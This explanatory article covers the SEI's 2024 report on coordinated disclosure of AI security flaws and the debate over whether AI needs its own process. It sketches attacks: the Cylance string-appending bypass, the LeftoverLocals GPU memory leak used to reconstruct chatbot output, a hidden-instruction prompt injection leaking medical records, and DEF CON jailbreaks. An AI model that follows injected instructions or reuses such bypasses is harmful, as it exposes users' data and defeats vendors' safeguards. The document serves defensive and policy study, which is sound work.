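# The Software Engineering Institute's 2024 report on coordinated disclosure for AI and machine learning systems

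## The report and the disclosure process behind it

*Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* is a report on who should be told when someone finds a security flaw in an AI system, and who should fix it. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center that Carnegie Mellon University runs with funding from the US Department of Defense, published it on August 20, 2024. Allen Householder led its nine authors. Since 1988, the SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has passed information about software vulnerabilities between the people who find them and the companies that can fix them. The report gathers what CERT/CC learned from cases involving AI.

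This evidence comes from experience rather than a measured sample, so it can show that a difficulty comes up in practice and how an experienced practitioner sees it, but not how often it comes up. People also tend to call in a coordinator when a case involves many companies or has turned into a dispute, according to CERT/CC's handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, so the caseload probably leans toward difficult cases.

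### An ordinary case

The process behind the report is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which whoever finds a vulnerability, the affected companies and sometimes an intermediary share information about it privately, work on a remedy, and then tell the public. CERT/CC defines "vulnerability" broadly as any conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. A coding mistake, a bad setting, a design decision, or a change in the system's environment can create a vulnerability.

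Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on the internet can open a home router's settings page without a password. The researcher is the finder, and becomes the reporter by writing to the router's manufacturer, the vendor. Reports sent through general customer support may be overlooked or leaked by accident, according to TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox*, an article on joint guidance from American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies. If the report reaches the right people, they check that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is compared with their other repairs, and then write and test a patch.

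If the faulty code is in a component that twenty other manufacturers also build into their routers, one researcher would have to find and persuade all of them. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can instead contact the vendors, try to get them working to one timetable and help settle when to publish. CERT/CC receives reports and runs cases on an online platform called VINCE. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until the agreed date, under an embargo, because a public warning without a remedy can give attackers the advantage. Each extra party and each extra week makes a leak more likely, and a second researcher may find the same flaw. If attackers are already using it, CERT/CC advises speeding up publication.

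On the day, the vendors release their patches. By then the vulnerability normally has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a standard public number that identifies the flaw. CERT/CC may also publish its own advisory, called a vulnerability note, with a number that begins with VU#. The routers stay open to attack until their owners install the patch. A patch that removes the faulty code is a fix. An owner who can't install it may settle for a mitigation, such as switching off access from the internet, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to reach.

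The story takes two things for granted: that some vendor owns the faulty code, and that the vendor can change it and be done.

### Where a model differs from a program

Programmers write ordinary software instruction by instruction, so a fault usually sits in some line that they can find and rewrite. Engineers produce a machine learning model by running an algorithm, here meaning a mathematical procedure for learning, on a large body of examples. The usual procedure for neural networks is gradient descent, which starts with roughly random numbers called weights. It compares the model's output with the right answer, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, and changes each weight slightly in that direction. After many rounds, the engineers save the weights as the trained model, or model object. The model's behavior depends on all the weights together, so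 if it misclassifies a stop sign with a few stickers on it, there is generally no single wrong number to correct.

An AI product contains data, software libraries, hardware and ordinary code as well as a model, and those parts can have the same kinds of flaws as in other products. A buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory) in TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, received the identifier CVE-2018-10055, as a flaw in other software would. The model itself may come from another company. In *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response*, CERT/CC compares such models to the precompiled drivers in household devices, because developers build both into products as opaque objects and may struggle to examine their security.

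### The 2020 thought experiment

Householder had worked on the problem for some years before the report. He and Nathan VanHoudnos were two of the four SEI researchers who wrote *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). The paper is about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. CERT/CC had just published a vulnerability note that could serve as a test case, VU#425163, which had no CVE identifier. In it, CERT/CC warned that if a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) is trained by gradient descent, an attacker can craft inputs that make it give any wrong answer the attacker chooses.

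The US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have a CVE number, and when federal rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed there. Commercial scanning tools also rely on these numbers, identifying a program's version and looking up the numbers attached to it. A flaw without a number therefore tends to go unnoticed. Spring and colleagues also hoped that a common identifier might give machine learning researchers and security staff, who had little shared vocabulary, something to talk about.

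They ran the experiment twice, once with the number assigned to an algorithm and once with it assigned to a trained model object. A number on an algorithm such as gradient descent would cover every model trained with it, while a number on a trained model object would cover only one version of a particular file. Both times they went through the six areas into which incident response teams divide vulnerability management: discovery, report intake, analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

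Discovery would hardly change for algorithms, except that the researchers who wrote more than 1,900 academic papers on fooling models would count as vulnerability finders. Intake is harder because staff have to rank what comes in. They usually use CVSS, a severity score that runs up to 10 and assumes the reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues tried it on VU#425163. The attacker can work over a network, can automate the attack, and needs neither a login nor any help from the user. The damage can spread from the model to whatever the model controls, and since an attack of this type might push a Tesla on autopilot into another lane, the worst case includes a crash. The score comes out at 10.0 even if the attack reveals no confidential data. Spring and colleagues didn't think this was reasonable, and suspected that the problem was with CVSS rather than the flaw. An algorithm can end up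 in almost any product, so it is hard to say what a "reasonable" worst case would be.

No one keeps a record of which products use which algorithms, so a security team analyzing a flaw can't tell whether it affects them, and a coordinator can't tell whom to contact. Gradient descent also has no owner. As CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* points out, the people who first described it could write another paper, but that wouldn't fix anything already in use.

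Security researchers mostly give vendors some time before publishing a flaw, while researchers who study attacks on models tended to publish immediately without warning anyone. Spring and colleagues thought a conflict between the two customs was almost certain and declined to predict the outcome. Simple scans probably would not detect the flaw, and nobody knew how to remove it. Numbering it might therefore change nothing in practice, or owners might learn exactly which systems were vulnerable but have no fix to install. They acknowledged that this second possibility was slightly exaggerated, since an owner can still restrict access to the system or decide that it isn't worth the risk.

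The authors concluded that VU#425163 seems to deserve a CVE number under a literal reading of the CVE program's rules. Those rules depend partly on whether a technology can be used safely. Floating-point arithmetic, the way computers handle fractions, has known errors but also known safe practices, so each program that ignores those practices gets its own number. No one knew a safe practice for gradient descent, which points to a single number for the whole algorithm. Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts still felt that it should not get one, and the paper leaves the disagreement unresolved. They noted that an attacker may have no way to feed inputs to a given model, in which case the flaw does no harm there. Many organizations also require themselves to fix every numbered vulnerability promptly, and this one had no fix. They would have preferred to classify it as a weakness, a general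 type of mistake of which particular vulnerabilities are examples.

For the second run, Spring and colleagues needed a known flaw in a known model. They chose a printed T-shirt pattern, designed by other researchers, that hid its wearer from two popular object detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2. They named the imaginary entry CVE-tee. A model proved easier to handle than an algorithm in some respects, because it has a version and may stay in circulation for years. Apple may have set a precedent when it addressed a Face ID vulnerability, CVE-2019-8760, by improving the machine learning models behind it. Advice about a model can also be more concrete. For gradient descent in general, there is little to recommend beyond filtering inputs and monitoring outputs. To counter the T-shirt, a site could require uniforms or switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is much harder to produce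 than a printed one.

The missing list and the clash over timing remained, and some things got worse. Every trained model of the day was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defenses, so every release would come with an open entry. Researchers might see the entry as a black mark and stop sharing their models. The authors still expected no more than several hundred model entries a year, compared with the roughly 20,000 CVE identifiers that the program assigned in 2019. That estimate looks low if every released model gets an entry, and it could hold only while few models were in wide circulation.

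Overall, they judged the changes "simultaneously minor and revolutionary". The rules could stay as they were, and the extra volume looked manageable. But entries would remain open for an unknown length of time, and severity scores and publication customs did not fit. They made no strong recommendation for or against the identifiers, but urged the two communities to build links either way.

All this is reasoning by experienced practitioners and was not tested in a trial. No vendor received a number, and nobody measured a response. The worked examples are classifiers and image detectors, which differ greatly from the chatbots and agents that came later. The report left out fairness and bias because people don't usually consider these security questions, a choice others later disputed. Within security, it allowed that what counts as a vulnerability can change as technology does. It cited Householder's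 argument that buildings had no airplane-related vulnerabilities until somebody invented airplanes. In the same way, stickers on a stop sign became a machine learning vulnerability once cars began to drive themselves.

### From the paper to the report

Participants at a July 2022 workshop again considered whether standard vulnerability processes could handle AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, by Musser, Lohn and colleagues, including Jonathan Spring, reports on the workshop. In the summer of 2023, SEI researchers saw an urgent need for a body that would work out how to respond to AI security incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. That November, the university announced the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT).

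According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement, *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team would analyze and respond to threats and incidents that arise from AI, and lead research on incident response and vulnerability mitigation. It would focus on critical infrastructure and defense but also cover areas such as shopping platforms, drawing on experts from across the university. It would also help develop the response capabilities that President Biden's executive order on AI had called for. Anyone who found a vulnerability in an AI system was to report it through CERT/CC's existing web form. By 2024, the team's leaders were presenting first lessons.

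In February 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee called for a separate process dedicated to flaws in AI in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024). The following month, Householder opened a task on the public site where CERT/CC maintains its handbook. Posting as ahouseholder in *CVD for AI/ML* (2024), he wrote that the handbook needed to cover AI, perhaps as a special topic like its material on internet-connected devices, and that any addition should extend the 2020 paper. In his next comment, he linked to the finished report in KiltHub, the university's online repository, and proposed adding its content to the handbook.

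## The report's view: AI vulnerabilities belong in the existing process

Householder's proposal to add the report's content to CERT/CC's handbook treated AI as one more special topic within coordinated disclosure. Lauren McIlvenny, another of the report's authors, had taken much the same position in May 2024. At the RSA Conference, an annual security conference, she and Gregory Touhill, the head of the SEI's cybersecurity division, presented what the AISIRT had learned in its first months. Infosecurity Magazine listed their lessons, beginning with "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities". They also said that AI systems differ from traditional IT in several ways, and that security processes are mature but should keep evolving to support AI. They thought security teams could handle the differences by adjusting their existing process.

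The argument starts from CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which depends on whether someone can break a security policy, not how. If a stranger can get customers' addresses from an online shop, the shop has a vulnerability, whether the stranger typed a database command into a search box (SQL injection) or hid an instruction in a message to the shop's chatbot (prompt injection). In both cases, someone has to tell the shop, and the shop has to stop the leak.

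Precedent also supports handling AI vulnerabilities through the existing process. CERT/CC studied internet-connected devices in 2014 and 2015 and listed what seemed to set them apart from ordinary computers. It later decided that many of these challenges weren't unique to them, and rewrote the list to cover AI, mobile and web systems too. McIlvenny has compared AI with industrial control systems and cloud computing, whose engineers also had to start working with the security community, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. These precedents are a good reason to expect AI vulnerabilities to overlap with those of other systems, but a list first written for internet-connected devices is better suited to finding problems AI shares with them than problems only models have.

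The SEI built the AISIRT on the same assumption. The team began work in August 2023, before its public announcement, and was fully running by October. It is structured like a traditional incident response team, with system administrators, network engineers and threat researchers, plus machine learning practitioners. McIlvenny said the team's idea of a vulnerability included ordinary software flaws, weaknesses that let attackers fool a model, and flaws that allow a combined attack on the software and the model.

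### Confirming a flaw that appears only sometimes

Before a vendor repairs a reported flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real. With the router, the analyst can open the settings page without a password every time. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a leak for the finder may be refused when the analyst tries it.

Suppose an attack works 3% of the time and each try is independent. An analyst who tries it ten times has a 74% chance of seeing it fail every time, and may close the report as a mistake. The chance that *n* tries all fail is 0.97ⁿ, so the analyst needs about 99 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

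The same arithmetic applies after the repair. Suppose the vendor runs the attack 100 times and it fails every time. If the true success rate were still 3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%, and the repair may have done nothing. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the vendor would need about 3,000 failures in a row. At a 3% success rate, an attacker with a script can still expect 30 successes in 1,000 tries.

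In practice the attempts may not be independent, and the company may have changed the model or its settings since the finder's test. A usable report would have to give the model version, settings, exact prompts, and number of attempts and successes. None of this requires a new disclosure process, but it makes checking slower and leaves more room for disagreement.

Opacity makes the analysis harder still. CERT/CC points out that analysts can often observe a model's inputs and outputs, but its internal operation is hard to interpret, even for its creators. Many AI systems are also accessed through another company's programming interface. CERT/CC argues that a determined attacker can get past such obstacles, while the vendor may be unable to test its own product properly. McIlvenny and Touhill reported a similar problem from the AISIRT's work: the complexity of AI systems made it harder to rank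 reports and diagnose faults, and tools for finding vulnerabilities were still lacking.

### Deciding when a model is fixed

CERT/CC says that in its conversations with AI developers, it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability might mean. A developer can retrain the model, which may change its behavior on inputs unrelated to the flaw, or leave the model unchanged and put filters around it. CERT/CC had encountered this problem five years before the report, in a case about antivirus software.

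Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold a product that used a neural network to detect malicious programs. Two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber found that the network relied heavily on certain strings of text. When they added those strings to the end of a malicious file, the product usually classified it as harmless. An attacker didn't have to rewrite the malware or understand machine learning. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers reported that the method worked on all of the top ten malicious programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The analysis, the bypass and the blog post took them about a week.

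The two researchers published the bypass on July 18, 2019, without telling Cylance first, because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability". They withheld some details to prevent abuse, according to SecurityWeek, but Cylance had no patch and needed three days to produce one. This is a practical argument for CERT/CC's broad definition, because the researchers might have given Cylance those three days in private if they had thought of the bypass as a vulnerability.

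CERT/CC became involved afterward and on August 1 published a vulnerability note by Jonathan Spring and Householder, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The note gives the reported success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance's internal tests found 50%. Cylance also objected to the description "universal bypass", saying the technique got past only one component of the product and only in certain circumstances. Spring and Householder printed both rates and observed that an attacker would need little effort either way. A coordinator can often handle a disputed success rate like this, because the parties may still agree that the attack works often enough to need a repair.

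Cylance's patch added checks to detect tampering with the features, which are the file properties that the model uses. It also changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and it removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Distribution was simpler than in the router case because any product that connected to Cylance's servers installed the patch automatically. Cylance declared the vulnerability "fully remediated".

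CERT/CC was less sure. Spring and Householder expected the patch to stop the strings Skylight had used and to make similar tricks harder to find, but they thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left an attacker enough room to fool the model. They based this on the model's resemblance to neural networks that people had fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars, and acknowledged that they knew of no public evidence on whether a file's structure would limit an attacker more than in those cases. They advised customers to use other defenses as well as the patch.

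Both statements could be true, because the patch was a fix for Skylight's strings but at best a mitigation for the general method of finding influential features and adding them to a file. In ordinary disclosure, the parties know they can end the embargo and close the case once a fix is released. When a model is involved, they may have to agree beforehand on what they are trying to stop, or they won't be able to tell when they are done.

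The Cylance flaw never received a CVE identifier, and the severity fields in the note are empty. This probably mattered little to customers whose software updated itself. It would matter more for a model that people download and run on their own machines, because scanning tools would miss a flaw without an identifier.

### Finding the responsible vendor

Suppose a clinic buys a chatbot for its patients from a software company, which uses a model that a second company trained and a third company hosts. A patient uploads a document containing a hidden instruction, and the chatbot reveals someone else's medical record. The company that trained the model could try to make it more resistant to such instructions. The host could filter them out. The software company could prevent the chatbot from opening any record but the current patient's, and the clinic could disconnect the chatbot from its records.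 Each has some reason to say that another should act.

This makes it harder for the finder to work out whom to tell and for the parties to decide who owes a remedy. A coordinator can contact all four companies, as it would contact twenty router makers that share a faulty component. But the router makers are waiting for one supplier to correct its code. In the clinic's case, the weakness may be in the model even though the software company, which didn't create it, can remedy it most quickly and reliably. McIlvenny and Touhill found that AI vulnerabilities occur throughout the system, which suggests that such cases aren't unusual, although they gave no count.

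The companies may also be new to vulnerability disclosure, and CERT/CC often finds that new vendors aren't ready to receive reports from outsiders. Some are small or young and have no security response team. Others have long experience in their own field, including safety engineering, but haven't thought through what happens when they connect a product to a network. An AI start-up would fit the first description, and a medical equipment maker that adds a model to its devices might fit the second. CERT/CC's staff say they often have to repeat decades of debate about disclosure with vendors, who seem to go through something like the stages of grief, from denial and anger to acceptance.

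CERT/CC also describes the threat models behind many AI systems as naive. A threat model is a developer's account, written or assumed, of who might attack a system and how. When several companies build one product, each may assume that another has dealt with hostile inputs.

### Reaching everyone in the supply chain

A developer who incorporates someone else's library or model can inherit flaws that people discover years later. CERT/CC frequently sees developers do this without planning how they would repair such flaws. An AI system may depend on one specific version of a third-party model, so even a developer who wants to update it may have trouble doing so. Tampered training data can also affect every model trained on it. To warn the people affected, a coordinator has to know who used which libraries, models and data.

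In the LeftoverLocals case, which CERT/CC coordinated in 2023 and 2024, the shared component was hardware. Large models run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform many calculations at once. Programs on a GPU use a small, fast working area called local memory. The affected chips didn't clear this memory between programs, so an attacker's program could read data left by someone else's. The attack code could be under ten lines long.

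*LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes how researchers at the security company Trail of Bits used the flaw to eavesdrop on a chatbot. A language model computes in layers, and each layer leaves fragments in local memory. The attacker first collects about 80 megabytes of the model's weights, enough to recognize which publicly available model the victim is running, and downloads a copy. The last layer multiplies a large table of weights, which the attacker now has, by an input of about 4 kilobytes, which is small enough to fit entirely in local memory. The attacker steals this input, repeats the multiplication and reads the chatbot's answer, with an occasional missing, repeated or wrong word.

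The attack works only if the attacker can already run programs on the same machine and the victim is using a model whose weights are public. For the demonstration, Trail of Bits also replaced one of the chatbot software's calculation routines with a more typical one of its own.

According to SC Media, CERT/CC began contacting vendors on September 11, 2023. The parties published on January 16, 2024, when the seven GPU makers were in very different positions.

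| GPU maker | Position at publication |
|---|---|
| AMD | Affected; mitigations due from March 2024 |
| Apple | Affected; first replied on January 13; had fixed its newest chips, but a MacBook Air with an M2 chip still appeared exposed |
| Qualcomm | Affected; had a firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Some chips affected, as Google confirmed; had released a fix to customers in December |
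| Nvidia | Told Trail of Bits that its devices were not affected |
| Arm | Told Trail of Bits that its devices were not affected |
| Intel | Did not reply; Trail of Bits tested at least one of its GPUs and did not see the flaw |

After four months of work by an experienced coordinator, one large vendor had only just answered and another was still about two months from offering a mitigation. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company's eventual remedy was a new operating mode that stops programs from running side by side on the GPU and clears data between them. Users who couldn't wait could instead rewrite every GPU program they used so that it erased its local memory before finishing. They then had to make sure that the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, didn't remove the erasing step as unnecessary. Trail of Bits thought many users would find this difficult.

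Unlike in the Cylance case, vendors learned of the flaw through the process before the public did, and a single identifier, CVE-2023-4969, covered it across different makers' chips. The Khronos Group, which maintains widely used standards for programming GPUs, also took part. CERT/CC expected that a lasting fix would require hardware makers, library providers, programmers, system integrators and standards bodies to cooperate.

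LeftoverLocals is close to the best case for the SEI's position. A chatbot user lost privacy because of a failure to keep one program's memory from another, a problem security teams have dealt with for decades. The flaw would exist even if nobody had ever run a language model on a GPU. Cylance is a harder test, because the flaw lay in what the model had learned. In that case, CERT/CC's methods produced a clear public warning and sensible advice, but no identifier and no assurance that the repair would hold against a slightly different attack.

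### Advice to developers

Staff at the Software Engineering Institute have given developers fairly consistent advice in these case notes, in the list of challenges and at the RSA Conference. Most of it follows from the uncertainty over whether a model can be fixed, which means a product shouldn't depend on the model alone. In the Cylance note, CERT/CC told makers of security products to keep older methods, such as rules and the signatures of known malware, alongside machine learning, because attackers would still be able to manipulate the machine learning.

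McIlvenny and Touhill also recommended having testers play the attacker throughout development, because this can reveal serious weaknesses early. The Cylance note recommends three free toolkits for generating deceptive inputs: CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. These toolkits mainly try known attacks, so a good result is weak evidence that a system can resist new ones. They would still catch attacks that take little effort, such as the Cylance bypass.

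McIlvenny and Touhill also called for security training designed for AI developers. One reason for this training is the naive threat models that CERT/CC complains of, and another is cost. CERT/CC believes that developers who skimp on security to keep a system light pay much more later, when somebody finds the flaw in a system already in use.

Developers also need a secure way to update a product after delivery. People often discover vulnerabilities long afterward, and a system that nobody can update becomes less safe with each discovery. For an AI product, developers would need to be able to replace a third-party model as well as the surrounding code. CERT/CC often contacts vendors who are surprised to hear from it, so a company would do well to decide before the first vulnerability report arrives who will read it.

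### Advice to coordinators

The report mainly advises coordinators to keep the existing process and be flexible about its terms. CERT/CC doesn't think there is a single right answer about when to publish, and wants vendors and researchers to reconsider the timing of reports and how much detail they include, depending on the system affected. The operator of a web service can often fix a flaw quickly for most customers, while a device maker may have to replace hardware. An AI product may resemble either, depending on whether the flaw is in a hosted chatbot or in the chip it runs on.

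Coordinators also need people who understand models. The AISIRT includes machine learning practitioners in its cases and brings in outside specialists when necessary. Its team leader must be able to explain the technical side to the affected parties. Without such people, a coordinator would struggle to judge a dispute like the one over Cylance's success rates, or to see that a patch addressed the reported strings but not the method.

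The Cylance note is a good model for describing a partial repair, and is more useful to customers than just saying "fixed". In it, CERT/CC explained what the patch would probably stop, what it might not stop and why, and what readers could do about the remaining risk, such as having the email server or web proxy scan incoming files too.

CERT/CC says the main vulnerability databases, including its own, are heavily biased toward traditional computers because of their history. Coordinators can't solve this problem alone. The database operators CERT/CC spoke to were looking into wider coverage or already working on it, but it expected the gap to last for some time.

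McIlvenny expects the security field to change. Carnegie Mellon University quotes her as saying that AI researchers should come into the field, "learn what they can and change it where it needs to be changed". In 2024 she estimated that at least 20% of the AISIRT's structure would need to evolve.

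## The opposing view: AI flaws need a process of their own

Under McIlvenny's estimate, most of the existing process would stay in place. Critics of that estimate think AI needs something more thorough. Some say many AI harms have nothing to do with security, so a security process will miss them. Others say the process also fails when someone attacks a model.

### Harms that break no security policy

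Suppose a company sells an image generator, and nine of the first ten doctors it draws are men. Nobody has attacked the system or seen private data, but a user who notices the pattern may still want the company to deal with it. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) write that people mostly raise such complaints on social media, in the press or in court. That favors complainants with money and an audience, such as The New York Times in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The paper proposes a routine channel, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure (CFD), modeled on CVD.

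They define a flaw as unexpected behavior outside a model's stated intent and scope, with no attacker required. They contrast this with the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. CERT/CC's definition is broader but still depends on a security policy. Spring and colleagues left bias out of their 2020 paper, and Carnegie Mellon University invites people to send the AISIRT "AI attacks or vulnerabilities". The SEI report grew out of that security work, so the image generator is a gap in its coverage but doesn't count against its argument.

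Adding bias to the list of things CERT/CC accepts wouldn't be enough, because people expect models to make mistakes, and someone has to judge how serious each reported mistake is. A report that a spam filter missed one email is nearly useless, and even thousands of missed emails may call only for an update to the training data. But a simple method for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting, and a developer can't accept some errors even once.

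CFD begins with the model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's uses, performance and limits. Cattell and colleagues want to extend the card to the whole system, including any filters around the model. Under "intent", the vendor would say what the system is for, with measurable claims where possible. One sample claim is that an image generator shows people in particular careers at US demographic rates. Under "scope", the vendor would set the limits of use and list known problems that it doesn't expect to resolve within a year.

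Suppose the vendor has made that claim, and 40% of the country's doctors are women. The user submits the prompts and pictures, explains how they contradict the card, and says whether the error looks isolated or systematic. The vendor checks whether the pictures support the complaint, then decides whether the behavior is in scope and violates the intent. It may reject the report on statistical grounds or ask for more data.

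The vendor would have a point here. A generator that matched the 40% rate exactly would still produce nine or more men in a batch of ten about 5% of the time. A user who tried twenty professions with the same share of women would have about a 61% chance of getting at least one such batch. But if the user comes back with 500 pictures of doctors and only 110 show women, instead of the expected 200 or so, chance is no longer a believable explanation.

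If the vendor still refuses, the user can appeal to an independent panel. The panel can ask for the vendor's own data and examine it privately if it is too sensitive to show the user. It could also decline to recognize an error within industry standards, although a strict reading of the card would make even 39% a violation. If the panel accepts the report, the flaw would go into a public catalog modeled on CVE. The vendor would add the examples to its tests, and software would rerun them periodically, because a flaw repaired in one version can return in the next.

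In ordinary disclosure, a finder whose report the vendor rejects can publish it. Cattell and colleagues think this works badly for ethical complaints, because an unsound report can destroy trust in a fair system, and a vendor can dismiss a sound report with statistics that no outsider can check. Gleave, whose nonprofit tests models for many developers before release, makes a similar complaint in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. In Gleave's experience, the companies listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee to act. Security already has some outside adjudication. MITRE, which manages the CVE program, handles disputes over identifiers, and the bug bounty companies Bugcrowd and HackerOne offer appeals or mediation.

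The process is weak because the vendor writes the card. If the vendor had claimed nothing about demographics, the pictures of doctors would not have contradicted the card. Cattell and colleagues found Meta's card for Llama 2 extensive, but they found Mistral's card, for a model meant to go inside other systems, too sparse for their process. To address this, they propose a "common use" clause, which would require the vendor to add a purpose to the card once enough people use the model for it. The panel could also consider reports about common uses that the card leaves out. Cattell and colleagues don't say how many users are enough, and the process depends on vendors agreeing to take part.

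The paper's proposals also depart less from the existing process than they seem to. In a note for AI Village, the hacker community that hosted the trial, one of the paper's authors describes them as the minimum changes needed to reuse the CVE process for machine learning.

### The trial at DEF CON

The trial, Generative Red Team 2, took place in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that ran alongside a safety filter called WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. Each report had to show that the problem was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the model card.

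The judges sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure. In security, one working exploit is often enough. The judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and kept the $500 bounties for systematic failures. By the end of the first day, they had received so many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) that they stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer found both the original standard and the later change frustrating, but learned to show general failures and left with $2,350. Hackers can evidently learn to make a statistical case in a weekend, at least with judges coaching them.

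A policy researcher asked OLMo for legal advice, which it gave readily and sometimes wrongly. The model card could be read as supporting this use, so the vendor rewrote it to rule legal advice out. Lawyers had already submitted court briefs citing cases that chatbots had invented. McGregor and colleagues expect the new wording to make such harm much less likely among responsible users, but they didn't measure the effect. The vendor changed the card and left the model alone, which exposes a problem with defining flaws by intent, because a vendor can remove a flaw by narrowing the uses it says the model supports.

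While processing reports, the judges also discovered that WildGuard was set to be more permissive than they expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse instead of blocking the answer itself. CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability already covers bad settings, so this flaw needed no new category.

The trial provides little evidence about the independent panel. Cattell and colleagues had planned for outside experts to settle disputes, but McGregor and colleagues report that the vendor's representatives and their safety partners made the decisions, while volunteers helped participants argue their cases. Most participants also concentrated on getting past the safeguards, so the trial barely addressed the social harms that had motivated CFD. The logging worked better. The organizers recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide failed attempts.

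Judging the reports took a lot of work because each amounted to a small scientific paper. *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, by the person who ran the event, concludes that checking reports against a documented "contract" doesn't scale. If a report reveals a gap in the tests behind the card, someone has to revise the tests and the card even if the model stays the same. Doing this by hand at every company would be onerous. The paper instead proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests, from which a vendor would choose what to support. The idea is inspired by the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list of general types of mistake that security teams already use.

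### Attacks on the model itself

The SEI can leave bias to others, but not attacks, which are CERT/CC's business. *Securing AI*, a 2022 brief by Lohn and Hoffman of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), takes a middle position, keeping disclosure but expecting less from it. Patches for models often fix only part of a vulnerability, and they can be expensive or make the model perform worse. Lohn and Hoffman therefore want disclosures to concentrate on mitigations and to inform users as well as vendors, so that users can take more care, as the owner of an unsupported Windows XP computer must. CERT/CC had already done this in its Cylance note, so the existing process can accommodate the advice.

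Two of the brief's other observations have aged less well. CSET warned that a flaw might exist in only one user's model, because vendors often tailor models to each user. That fits a spam filter trained on one person's mail better than a chatbot shared by millions. The brief also described attacks on models as prone to fail and more useful as warnings than as threats. The Cylance bypass was already a counterexample, and participants at DEF CON could mass-produce working jailbreaks. The brief's recommendation to include a working exploit in a disclosure still makes sense, because a vendor may have no other way to tell whether its version is affected.

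The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been firmer in treating AI security as a continuation of software security. In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, a post on the agency's blog, Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software, so its engineers should begin with the security practices that other software engineers use. Spring, who had led the undecided 2020 paper, wrote with Lai that AI engineers "must institute" identifiers such as CVE numbers. They also point out that an attacker can make a model give a wrong answer by breaking into the computer that runs it, which attackers already know how to do, instead of fooling the model. Attacks specific to AI therefore matter most once the rest of the system is secure.

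Lai and Spring accept that some problems will remain even then. Inputs designed to cause misclassification are conceptually similar to ordinary input errors, but they are "practically different". Classifying AI as software is a good reason to start with the existing process, but it doesn't show that the process will be enough.

Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2025), who consider only security, write in *Position* that applying existing methods to AI is "doomed to fail". They list eight shortcomings and regard five as relatively simple to address.

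| Shortcoming | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Goal of reporting: almost every model is open to known types of attack, so cataloging weaknesses adds little | Record which weaknesses attackers exploit |
| Need for incident information: there are too many possible malicious inputs to test them all | Collect the inputs and methods that attackers use, and test against those |
| Handling of each event: engineers, lawyers and press staff can't work through every case if any query may be an attack | Make reporting easy, reusing documents such as model cards |
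| Responsible disclosure: the vendor may have no fix by the agreed date | Collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, giving vendors time to adapt |
| Boundary with ordinary security: a thief can copy a model's file or imitate the model by querying it repeatedly | Record the attacker's steps and, if possible, the root cause |

Most of these remedies could be amendments to CVD. Publishing without a complete fix isn't new, as the LeftoverLocals case showed. The first objection is also overstated, because knowing in general that attackers can fool neural networks wouldn't have told Cylance's customers that a few strings of text could get malware past their antivirus software.

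Bieringer and colleagues consider the other three shortcomings unresolved. One is trade secrecy, because other companies can't reproduce an attack without the model and data, which the owner may want to keep private. An investigator could instead demonstrate the cause on a public model, but would first have to identify the cause correctly. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, might one day let a company show that its model made a certain error, but their use with AI is still at an early stage. Bieringer and colleagues say CVE deals with publicly available software whose flaws others can inspect, but the program also covers closed products, such as Apple's Face ID.

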